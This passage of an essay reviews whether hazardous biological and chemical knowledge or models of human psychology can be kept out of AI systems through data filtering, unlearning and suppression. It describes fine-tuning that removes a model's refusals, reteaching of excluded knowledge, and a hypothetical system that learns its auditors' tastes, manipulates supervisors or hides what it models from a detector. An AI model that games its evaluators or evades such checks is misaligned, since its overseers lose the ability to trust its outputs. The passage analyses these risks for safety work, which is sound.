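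### One failure or several

The formula suggests a best case for a single failure if its object changes with each practice. Engineers want the object to carry no information about a secret, but they can check it with only a limited set of readers, and a better reader finds what those missed. In debiasing, the object is the representation and the better reader is a new probe. In unlearning, the object is the weights and the better reader is someone who retrains them. In filtering, the object is the remaining data and the better reader is the model trained on them, which may learn from a misdated book or connect scattered clues. The extension to filtering is an inference that Xu and Strohmer do not propose. The shared account yields sensible advice for all three practices, which is never to rely on the reader that helped to build the system.

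But the limited readers in this analogy fail in different ways. An encoder is trained against its adversary, and an unlearned model is trained on its error on the forget set. Training rewards both for passing the test by any available means, and hiding the information is often the easiest. The documents in a training set don't change in response to the classifier that sorts them, so a filter that catches 98% of relevant documents in a fair sample should catch about 98% of similar documents elsewhere. An adversary's 50% accuracy, by contrast, is weak evidence of how well the next probe will do. A filter's misses are ordinary errors, which engineers can estimate and reduce. Reteaching doesn't fit the analogy, because the knowledge comes from outside the model.

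There is also a good argument that debiasing and unlearning fail in different ways. If they were the same failure, a fix for one should help with the other, but the best fixes for unlearning don't help with debiasing. Retraining from scratch leaves no old weights to recover knowledge from, yet an encoder trained from scratch on sentiment still revealed race, because each tweet it processed contained that information. Similarly, if the part of a network that had learned about gender were deleted, the rest could still pass on the words that reveal it.

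On this evidence, debiasing and unlearning share a testing mistake but need different remedies, while filtering mostly fails for other reasons. None of the papers frames the comparison this way. The name of a practice also doesn't reliably indicate how a particular system will behave. A distilled student and a network with its reserved weights deleted have both been through unlearning or something like it, yet both can behave much like filtered models. DETER filters the data, then trains on what the filter removed. For a model's stored knowledge, it is more informative to ask what the final weights were computed from and, separately, to measure how much training restores the knowledge.

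## Whether hazardous knowledge can be kept out of AI systems

Several developers already filter material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons out of their training data. How much protection this gives depends on whether an attacker can only use a chatbot or has downloaded the model. It also depends on whether the model can search the web for the missing facts or work them out.

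### What developers say they filter

In one of the more detailed accounts by a large company, Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of detecting CBRN content. The researchers chose a small language model that they had fine-tuned for the job. A much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did slightly better on test documents, but running it over a whole training corpus would have taken too much computing power. Adding Sonnet as a second check backfired, because the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained without any filter. The researchers suspect that their AI-written test documents were too unlike real training text.

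With the small classifier alone, filtering cut accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on harmless tests. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. This is a modest effect on a model that scored only somewhat above chance to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues got much closer to chance on one of their tests with a filter that allowed many more false alarms. Chen and colleagues left the question of how well their filter would withstand fine-tuning to future work.

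OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for its two open-weight gpt-oss models with the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o, concentrating on hazardous biology (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). It also cut several biology data sets by about half, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). That paper compares the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The gpt-oss model was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict.

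This case is a poor test of filtering, because half of the biology in a corpus of trillions of tokens is still a lot of biology, and o4-mini's data may have gone through the same weapons filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites it as an example of ineffective filtering.

It is hard to find out what other companies do. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that the large companies could filter in this way but are "incredibly secretive" about it. "Safety filtering" can also mean removing other kinds of material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and explicit content, and leaves filters for particular harms to future training runs.

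Recent policy documents favor filtering training data but don't rely on it alone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes filtering as one of the most durable defenses for models with public weights, but "not a complete defense". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for filters that developers can share.

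### Biological models trained without viruses

Filtering is easier for models of DNA and proteins, because databases record which organism a sequence comes from. Evo 2 is a public model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, its developers left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that this made Evo 2 worse at modelling human viruses and making related predictions.

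The developers of ESM3-open, a public protein model, left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data. Maiwald and colleagues report that this made the model much worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations and hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

Some teams include viruses in their training data. *Protein Set Transformer* presents a model trained on viral genomes. The model's developers judged the risk to be low because only 0.2% of the viruses in its data infect humans, which they argue is too few to influence the model much. That seems reasonable for this model, but filtering one public model's training data achieves less if another public model has learned the excluded information.

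### A user of a hosted model

Someone who can only send messages to a company's server can't change the model's weights. Suppression could be enough in that setting, because the hazardous knowledge can stay in the model as long as it never appears in an answer. O'Brien and colleagues consider this the only setting in which suppression is even plausibly effective.

Anthropic suppresses weapons-related answers with separate classifiers that screen its models' inputs and outputs. When it introduced these protections in 2025, it acknowledged that they might sometimes block legitimate questions. In a report on the protections, Anthropic lists ways an attacker might still get persistent help, all of which it considers unlikely. They include new jailbreaks that work for almost any question, abuse of the exemptions for trusted users, and theft of the model weights.

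Suppression also works only while it is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The lapse would have mattered much less if the model had lacked the hazardous knowledge. The risk of such lapses and the possibility of theft are the best reasons for a host to filter its training data too, even though a hosted model doesn't strictly need to lack that knowledge.

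### A model that can search the web

O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test suggests that keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model does not protect against a user whose model can search freely. To simulate an attacker, Wallace and colleagues trained a version of gpt-oss to browse the web, because OpenAI had already found that browsing substantially improves a model's results on tests of biological risk.

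Suppression can still work if the provider runs the search tool. In some of its tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI blocked certain websites, used a classifier to flag possible cheating in the model's browsing records, and had people review every flagged case. This was meant to keep the model from looking up test answers, but a provider could screen for hazardous pages the same way. Someone who runs a downloaded model can connect it to any search engine, and then neither filtering nor suppression helps.

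Filtering hazardous material out of the training data has some value even when a provider monitors its model for use of hazardous pages. If that monitoring were reliable, the filter would be unnecessary, because the same monitoring would catch hazardous knowledge that came from the weights. Since it isn't reliable, the filter still helps, because an attacker has to bring in the missing material through the prompt or the search tool, where the provider can see it.

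### Someone who holds the weights

Suppression gives almost no protection against someone who has the model's weights and can train them. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusals fell to almost zero with little or no loss in its scores on general benchmarks. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of public language models to disable their safeguards.

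Hazardous knowledge needs to be absent from the model rather than suppressed, and its absence protects best against someone who lacks the missing data. Such a person can remove every refusal and still have a model that doesn't know the subject. Suitable data may be hard to get. Wallace and colleagues remark that building some of their biology data sets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

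Even when a model lacks hazardous knowledge, someone who has the data can teach it that knowledge. Reteaching the protein models cost less than 80 dollars. Evidence from public biological models also suggests that excluded knowledge can be restored. Maiwald and colleagues mention an experiment in which fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded viral genomes improved some of its hazardous abilities, though without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can say how much of the lost ability this restored. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that fine-tuning sometimes restored excluded knowledge quickly. Simple linear probes also detected hazardous signals in models that nobody had retrained, so some of the information had apparently survived the filtering.

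The most expensive attack on a filtered model was less successful. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own training methods to simulate an attacker with strong technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The resulting model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

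This doesn't show that the filter was responsible, because there was no unfiltered gpt-oss to attack in the same way. Wallace and colleagues suggest that if halving the biology data made so little difference, an attacker may not gain much by putting the data back. Both models are also from 2025 and far behind today's, so the result can't be used to predict what the same attack would do now.

### A model that can work out what is missing

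Filtering can't keep out knowledge that a model can work out from the data that remains, such as the best move in a chess position. How much hazardous knowledge can be derived this way matters more as models get better at research.

Models can already work out answers that their training data don't contain. In July 2025, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students, by solving five of the six problems. The problems were new, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. Models have improved a great deal since then.

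A model can work out less by reasoning alone in biology than in mathematics. Even if it can propose a molecule this way, it usually takes an experiment to find out whether the molecule works.

Some practical knowledge seems much harder to derive. For one test in its model card, OpenAI had scientists write down laboratory procedures they had used themselves, then introduce realistic mistakes for models to find and fix. All the models, including the attacker's version of gpt-oss, scored below 36.4%, the threshold OpenAI set at the 80th percentile of 12 human experts. The procedures had never been published and were not available online, so this comes close to testing knowledge that training left out. But the test dates from August 2025, and current models may well do better.

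Results from Maiwald and colleagues' protein models also suggest that some properties are easier to infer than others. In the two largest sizes, leaving viral proteins out of the training data hurt predictions of how mutations affect a virus's fitness more than predictions of how they affect a protein's stability. This is probably because stability depends on physics that all proteins share, so a model can learn about it from non-viral proteins.

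Nobody appears to have tested whether a filtered frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can work out the hazardous knowledge that its filter removed. None of the filtering studies discussed here did, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that passed a filter. The Olympiad result comes from a field that the models' training data presumably covered at length, whereas a filtered model would have to work without the most relevant papers. O'Brien and colleagues' models showed no sign of recovering the missing biology, but they were far too weak to answer the question.

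If a frontier model can derive hazardous knowledge from other facts, keeping that knowledge out of its training does not prevent the model from producing it, no matter who holds the weights. A developer could try to remove those facts too, but in much of biology and chemistry they are ordinary university course material. Suppression would work better here, because a provider can block a hazardous answer whether the model remembered it or derived it. For a downloaded model, the remaining protection lies outside AI. The Singapore Consensus, for example, recommends screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA.

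### Legitimate users, trusted users and refusals

People who develop vaccines need much of the same biology as people who would misuse it. When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, most of the harm was to ordinary chemistry and biology. The loss also depends on the subject. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as offensive hacking is to defensive cybersecurity. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields than on narrow behaviours.

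A developer could train a second frontier model with the missing knowledge for people it trusts, but that would be extremely expensive. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a cheaper method, GRAM, which the company developed with AE Studio. GRAM reserves a removable module for each hazardous subject, much like the removable parts of a network discussed earlier. With four subjects, each switched on or off, one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. A vetted virology laboratory could then use a version that includes the virology module, while everyone else uses one that doesn't.

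In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a GRAM module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering the training data did, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore. But the tests measured only how well the models predicted text. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some hazardous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either GRAM or filtering to separate.

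Trusted access also requires somebody to decide whom to trust. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, describes how Anthropic stopped several scientists' research in 2026 without being able to tell whether it was legitimate. Vetting people and institutions in advance may be easier than judging their questions one at a time, though it favors those with established credentials. Z.AI tried something similar with its model GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through Z.AI's servers, and finally Z.AI published the weights. This gives defenders a head start, but everyone eventually gets the same model.

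Filtering may also make it harder to teach a model to refuse. Rathi and Radford cite earlier studies in which models that had seen less toxic language were harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. In their own experiment, the word-filtered models learned to refuse well, but the document-filtered ones did not. Nearly all the filters that developers describe work on documents, so the document-filtering result may be more relevant.

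A company that hosts a model can avoid the problem by leaving recognition to a separate classifier that does know the subject, as Anthropic's system does. A user who downloads a model can switch such a classifier off, but good refusals matter less in a downloaded model because further training can remove them.

### A guarantee or a deterrent

Researchers disagree about what would count as success. Deeb and Roger define removal in a way that requires a guarantee, which a good enough filter can provide for facts that the remaining data don't reveal. But the guarantee covers only the weights as the developer released them. It doesn't cover cases where a user supplies the documents or retrains the model.

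Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Glarou and Jaggi judge their method by this standard, reporting that it multiplies the resources needed to restore medical knowledge by more than twenty.

Deterrence is the more realistic goal, but it is harder to reach with public weights than a large multiple suggests. The developer can't recall a model after release, while computing keeps getting cheaper. If the price of the necessary computing halved every year, a twentyfold increase in cost would be gone in a little over four years. A safeguard also has to deter everyone who might publish a retrained copy. Suppose 100 groups could do it, and each independently had a 2% chance of going ahead. The chance that at least one of them would is

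1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A claim about deterrence also means little unless it states the attacker's budget. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the longest fine-tuning run O'Brien and colleagues tried would cost about $50. Wallace and colleagues allowed their attacker at least 20,000 times as much. A filter could withstand the first attack but not the second, so a developer who reports only that it "resists fine-tuning" hasn't said which attackers it would stop.

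OpenAI used yet another standard when it decided to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues asked how much the model would add to what attackers could already download, and found that on most biology tests some other public model already scored about as well. This is a sensible question for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is available. But every developer can justify a release by comparing it with the previous one, and Tse and colleagues warn that a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one. They recommend that developers periodically review the overall trend in risk and adjust their release thresholds.

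## Whether human models can be kept out of AI systems

A developer who filters out weapons research discards a small part of the training data. Human models, meaning representations of how people think, judge or behave, would be much harder to keep out. People wrote nearly all the text that language models learn from, and most of it reveals something about how people think.

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant urged researchers to put more effort into AI systems that work without human models. Kumar worked at DeepMind and Garrabrant at MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI. They were concerned with artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They observed that practical research on making such systems safe almost always relied on human models, for example by training a system to predict which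 outcomes people would approve of.

### Auditing a transport plan

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine engineers who want an AI system to design the public transport of a new city. The engineers aren't sure that the system is safe, so they first run it on data from invented cities, some of them very odd. The designs look reasonable and come with figures and arguments in their favour. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the engineers should now use the system for the real city depends partly on whether the system models people.

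A system that knows about transport but not about people has no particular means of making a bad network look good to the engineers evaluating it. If it also models what people approve of, it can win approval with a good network or with one that merely appeals to the engineers. They can't easily tell the difference, because they are relying on their own judgment to test the network. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. As the student's score rises, it reveals less about what the student knows.

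Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose half of all the designs are good and the engineers approve 90% of the good ones. If they also approve 10% of the bad ones, the chance that an approved design is good is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

Now suppose the system has learned the engineers' tastes, and they approve 60% of its bad designs. The chance that an approved design is good falls to 60%, although the engineers are as careful as before.

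Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independence. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the auditors' judgment of them.

Leaving out human models doesn't fully solve the problem. When engineers reject a flawed design, they usually change the system and try again, which favours versions whose flaws they fail to notice. If 20 versions each produced a bad design with an independent 10% chance of approval, the chance of at least one being approved would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

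Kumar and Garrabrant argue that this pressure is still weaker than the pressure on a system that models its judges, because it acts less often. The amounts of information support their argument. Twenty decisions to approve or reject can convey at most 20 bits about the engineers' judgment, whereas 100,000 yes-or-no ratings used in training could convey up to 100,000. But 20 bits can be enough to select a bad design that passes, as the 88% shows.

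### Programming errors and simulated people

Human models could also make programming errors more dangerous. Kumar and Garrabrant give the toy example of a system that pursues its goal with the sign reversed. If the goal encodes what people value, the system works towards what they most want to avoid. A puzzle-solving system with the same error might still do damage, but it would not be aiming for the outcomes that are worst for people.

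A less contrived danger is manipulation. A good psychological model helps a system predict what mistakes its supervisors will make and which of its activities they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change to a system that models people could produce one that manipulates them.

Another concern about human models is extortion. If a powerful system has an accurate record of what people value and tries to protect those things, someone else can influence the system by threatening them.

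Human models also raise two worries about what happens inside the system. A detailed enough model of a person might be conscious and able to suffer, a possibility the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". And because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them well might come to contain parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models increase this second risk only slightly.

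Suppressing a human model would do little against any of these dangers, so the proposal works only if the model is absent. An AI can use a psychological model to manipulate people just as well when inspectors can't find it, and a simulated person who suffers does so whether or not anyone can detect it.

### Training on science alone

A more specific version of the proposal, known as STEM AI, dates from 2020. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also examine its internal workings to make sure its computations did not involve any other subject.

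The case for building such a system has three premises:

1. A system without human models is safer than one that has them.
2. Developers can train a capable system without giving it human models.
3. The human models stay out once people start to correct and use the system.

### Whether ignorance of people makes a system safer

The first premise is plausible for a system of moderate ability. To deceive its operators and later turn on them, a system has to predict what they will notice and how they will respond, and it can't do that well if it knows almost nothing about people.

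The main objection is that keeping human models out of a system also rules out some useful safeguards. Supervisors may want to correct how a system reasons as well as what it concludes, but a system trained on such corrections will learn something about the people who make them. Without these corrections, a system has to develop its way of reasoning by trial and error, and the result may be very unlike human reasoning and so harder to check. Developers would lower the risk of manipulation but raise the risk of not understanding what they have built. Nobody knows which risk is larger, and supporters of the proposal cite this uncertainty as a reason to study both kinds of system.

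The advantage may also disappear in much more capable systems. More resources would help a system pursue almost any long-term goal, and people control most resources. The system would therefore have a reason to learn about people and might do so quickly, but it would have had no training in what they want. A developer who had trained a system to care about its users' wishes could at least hope that this training still had some effect.

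Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge the problem of how to put such a system to good use. Someone has to turn a vague wish, such as better transport, into an exact task that doesn't refer to what people want. Exact specifications tend to leave out things people care about, which is one reason researchers began to teach systems human preferences. And even if a system worked out how to build materials atom by atom, its owners would still have to decide what to do with the result.

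STEM AI also couldn't help much with making other AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about people and what they want. It could make matters worse by speeding up technology that helps others build dangerous systems. Its developers could try to offset this by choosing tasks with some safety benefit, such as developing a way to scan and simulate human brains, but it's unclear whether a system could do that without learning about people.

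This narrows the first premise but does not refute it. A system without human models seems less able to manipulate its operators, unless it is capable enough to learn how by itself, but it may not be safer overall.

### Chess games that reveal the players

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that even tasks that seem unrelated to people leak some information about their human origins. A transport system is for people, so it is hard to describe the task without mentioning them. Abstract puzzles have less to do with people, but they still contain some information about whoever designed them.

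Chess is a good test because a record of the moves contains no names, conversation or psychology. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on 16 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. One had 16 layers and 50 million parameters, and the other had 8 layers and 25 million. Both started from random weights and learned only to predict the next character in lists of moves such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", which did not include the players' ratings.

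Karvonen then trained linear probes to read the white player's strength from the models' internal representations between turns 25 and 35. The probes had to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 in Elo, a numerical chess rating that rises when a player wins and falls when they lose. For comparison, Karvonen also trained probes on networks of the same design with random weights.

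| Network | Probe accuracy after training | Probe accuracy with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 88.6% | 70.2% |
| 16 layers | 90.5% | 69.3% |

The random network in the right-hand column has learned nothing about chess or chess players, so its 69.3% comes from the moves themselves, which it passes on in scrambled form. If the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues applies here, both networks almost surely give different games different representations, so those representations contain the same amount of information about the player. Training increased the amount that a linear probe can use. If the two groups of players were equally large, the probe's accuracy on the trained network implies at least 0.55 bits of information about a player's group, compared with at least 0.11 bits for the random network.

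The test was easier than it sounds because it left out players with middling ratings, who played most of the games. When Karvonen had a probe estimate the exact rating instead, its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a random network. Chess players of similar strength are hard to tell apart from a few dozen moves, so the error reflects the difficulty of the task as much as the limits of the model.

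Karvonen tested whether the models use this information by changing their estimate of skill and checking whether their play changed. One way of finding a direction for skill was to subtract the average representation in 2,000 games by weak players from the average in 2,000 games by strong players. Karvonen added a skill direction to the models' internal calculations, or subtracted it, and had them play 5,000 games in each condition against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish. Some games started from the usual position and others after 20 random moves.

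| Model and starting position | Games won, no change | Games won, skill added | Games won, skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, usual start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, usual start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves, the model may continue the game as two weak players would. Adding the skill direction would counteract this, which could explain why it helped so much more in these games. If so, the model plays partly by estimating what sort of person is playing.

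An estimate of players' strength is a human model by the definition used here, though a very thin one. It probably arose because it helped the model predict the next move, since strong and weak players make different moves in the same position. The sentiment encoder revealed race even though that information was less useful for its task.

### Finding data without people in them

One could reply that chess records were a poor choice because they record human behaviour, even if they look impersonal. AlphaZero's games against itself, by contrast, contained no human players whose habits it could learn. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly suggest that a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people.

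This is a good reply for games and for parts of mathematics, where a computer can generate problems and check the answers. It is harder to extend to the rest of science. A table of chemical or biological measurements needn't describe anybody, but people decided what to measure. A protein database contains more sequences from organisms that people study, eat or catch diseases from. A library of formal proofs shows which theorems mathematicians thought worth proving. These traces may matter even if each is faint, because the experiment with the unnamed city suggests that a model can combine many faint clues.

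Scientific writing contains a great deal of information about how people think. A physics textbook explains what its author expects students to find confusing, and a research paper is written to persuade its readers. A filter for risky biology can keep most documents, but a filter for human models would have to discard almost every document in an ordinary training corpus, including the ones that teach science best. Developers would have to build a new corpus from simulations, measurements and machine-checked mathematics.

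A less demanding version would exclude only situations in which somebody predicts how others will react to what they do. Strategy, negotiation and deception all depend on this skill. A system could then know, for example, that people exist and have bodies, without any practice in predicting their reactions. Even this version would rule out Karvonen's training data, since a chess player constantly has to predict how an opponent will reply. And a system that is poor at anticipating its operators may still act against them, though it would be worse at hiding it.

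The second premise therefore fails if it means that a system should have no information about people. It is more credible if it means that a system should lack detailed knowledge of human psychology, but then developers need to say how much knowledge is too much.

### How human information returns through feedback

Hazardous knowledge returns to a filtered model when someone supplies it, usually against the developer's wishes. With human models, the developer may supply the missing information during ordinary work.

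Suppose a developer wants to improve a system trained on physics problems. If a computer compares the system's predictions with measurements, the feedback contains little about people beyond the choice of problems. If physicists read its reasoning and mark which steps they find convincing, the feedback also contains information about the physicists. To satisfy them, the system has to learn something about what they find convincing, which is the knowledge that made the transport audit unreliable.

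Critics of the proposal have argued that the task matters more than the source of the feedback. A system for selling insurance needs a detailed model of its customers no matter who trains it, while a system for designing magnets needs hardly any. Supporters have replied that feedback on reasoning brings in human information even when the task has nothing to do with people. These positions are compatible, since such feedback would add little to what a marketing task already teaches about people but could be the main source of that information in a physics task. Nobody seems to have measured how much it adds in either kind of task.

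The most obvious way to keep human models out of an AI system is to reward only results that a computer can check. But developers who do this give up correcting bad reasoning that happens to produce good answers. Many safety researchers consider such correction essential, and it is one of the main ways to supervise a system.

Selection also lets in information about people, even if no person ever rates an answer. Each time a developer releases the version whose answers its staff like best, the choice passes on a few bits of information about their taste. Developers make many such choices over the life of a product.

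A system that has never read about people could also learn about them from its users' messages, just as filtered models could use biology supplied in the prompt. A system for magnets could reduce this risk by accepting only numbers and formulas, but a general assistant could not restrict its input this way.

### Whether a system could learn about people by itself

Even without feedback from people, a sufficiently general system might acquire human models because they are useful. For example, a system might be able to learn to repair a kind of machine that didn't exist when its developers trained it. They could leave out or switch off any part designed for predicting people, but the ability that lets the system understand an unfamiliar machine might also let it understand an unfamiliar person. Critics of the proposal consider this a serious problem because predicting and influencing people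 is useful for almost any goal a system might pursue around them.

This objection assumes that the system has some evidence about people. Human psychology could have turned out differently, so a system can't work out from physics which jokes people find funny or which excuses they accept.

The bound on what training data reveal doesn't rule out a system working out general facts about agents. It can infer from logic and game theory that an agent with a goal usually resists interference with that goal. It might also examine its own program and conclude that somebody built it. It could then make plans that account for its makers as agents of some kind, without knowing anything specifically human about them. Such plans would probably be cruder than those of a system that had read many novels, but they could still be dangerous.

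A sealed system would therefore probably remain ignorant of most human psychology. But a system that reads the news, talks to customers or runs experiments alongside laboratory staff gets new evidence about people every day, and filtering its original training data can't prevent it from learning from that evidence. The third premise holds only for systems with very restricted contact with people, which also have the fewest uses.

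An alternative is to allow the knowledge but discourage its use. Engineers would build a detector for when a system is reasoning about manipulating people, and train the system to avoid triggering it. The detector would have to learn from labelled examples, so it could miss forms of manipulation that the examples didn't cover. As in adversarial debiasing, the system might also learn to manipulate people in ways the detector doesn't recognise.

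### An inspection that wrongly certifies absence

The debate that followed *Thoughts on Human Models* produced another argument for keeping human models out of AI systems, concerning what inspectors can hope to recognise inside them. This argument may be stronger than those in the original post.

If a system is allowed to think about people because its work requires it, inspectors have to tell whether it is considering what its supervisors want in order to help them or to mislead them. Much of the calculation could be the same in both cases. Inspectors have an easier job if the system should be thinking only about physics, because they can treat any sign of thought about people as a warning without having to judge the system's intentions.

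This argument assumes only that inspectors will find it much easier to tell whether a system is modeling physics or people than to tell whether it is modeling people honestly or in order to manipulate them. That seems right, although today's methods for reading a network's internal states would have trouble with either task in a very capable system. The argument doesn't assume that a system that models people is likely to become manipulative.

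But the argument works only if the human model has been removed. If training has merely suppressed it, the inspectors will find nothing and certify that the system doesn't think about people. This false certificate would change how they treat everything else the system produces. In the transport example, engineers who believed that the system had no human model would take their approval of a design to mean a 90% chance that it was good. If the system did have one, the true chance would be 60%. They might have been better off without the inspection, because they would have remained suspicious.

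Supporters of the proposal have used debiasing as an example of the kind of test they have in mind. A bank that wants its credit scores to ignore race can check whether race is readable from the last layer of its network, and then train the network until it isn't. They add that a test for thoughts about people would have to be much better. A bank that relied on an adversary like Elazar and Goldberg's, for instance, would have wrongly certified that race was no longer readable.

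Filtering is less exposed to this problem, which is the best defense of the proposal. Leaving people out of the training data doesn't reward the system for hiding a human model from a detector. If the developer also uses the detector only after training, and it finds nothing, that is fairly good evidence that the system has no human model, though not proof. But if the developer keeps discarding versions that fail the detector's test until one passes, the test gradually loses its value, as the engineers' approval did after 20 attempts.

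If a model trained on lists of chess moves already estimates the players' strength, a detector sensitive enough to find any information about people would probably flag almost every useful system. Engineers would have to set a threshold above which a human model counts as dangerous. To set it, they would have to judge which kinds of human modelling are acceptable, a judgment the inspection was supposed to make unnecessary.

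Mutual information alone can't set the threshold. A system with extensive information about biology has information about human bodies, and one with information about the history of physics has information about physicists, but neither is much evidence of an ability to manipulate people. A better measure would count only the information about people that can't be inferred from general scientific knowledge. There is not yet a practical way to compute such a measure for a large network.

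### Reducing human information without eliminating it

Perhaps the proposal doesn't require removing all information about people. Knowing that a chess player is probably rated above 2050 is far from knowing how to talk an engineer into disabling a safeguard. A system with only faint traces of information about people would find manipulation harder than a model trained on millions of arguments, confessions and sales pitches. On this view, the leaks that Kumar and Garrabrant concede don't matter much, and each reduction in human information makes a system somewhat safer.

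That would support a policy that is much easier to carry out than STEM AI. Companies and governments could favour AI for physics and engineering over AI for sales and political campaigns, however it is trained. This doesn't require a new training corpus, and it reduces the demand for systems that are good at influencing people. Even some researchers who doubt that developers can do without human models agree with this policy.

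A partial human model could be worse in some respects than either a full one or none. Kumar and Garrabrant remark that if modelling people is a good idea, developers should do it very well, and if it is a bad idea, they should not do it at all. A system might learn enough about people to exploit their mistakes but too little to understand what they would want it to do. Whether this happens depends on which kind of knowledge disappears first as developers remove human material, and none of the filtering experiments discussed here tested that. Researchers could study it by training several small models on text with different amounts of social content, then comparing how well they persuade people and how well they follow the intended meaning of vague instructions.

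Systems built without human models can excel, at least at a narrow range of tasks. AlphaZero is one example. Another is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods without learning from ordinary prose.

No publicly known system combines that lack of human material with the range of a modern language model. The general-purpose models that earned gold-medal scores at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad had learned from enormous amounts of human writing, even though mathematics should suit STEM AI especially well, since it has little to do with people and a computer can check the proofs. A company that excluded human material would give up the cheapest known source of general reasoning ability while its competitors kept using it.
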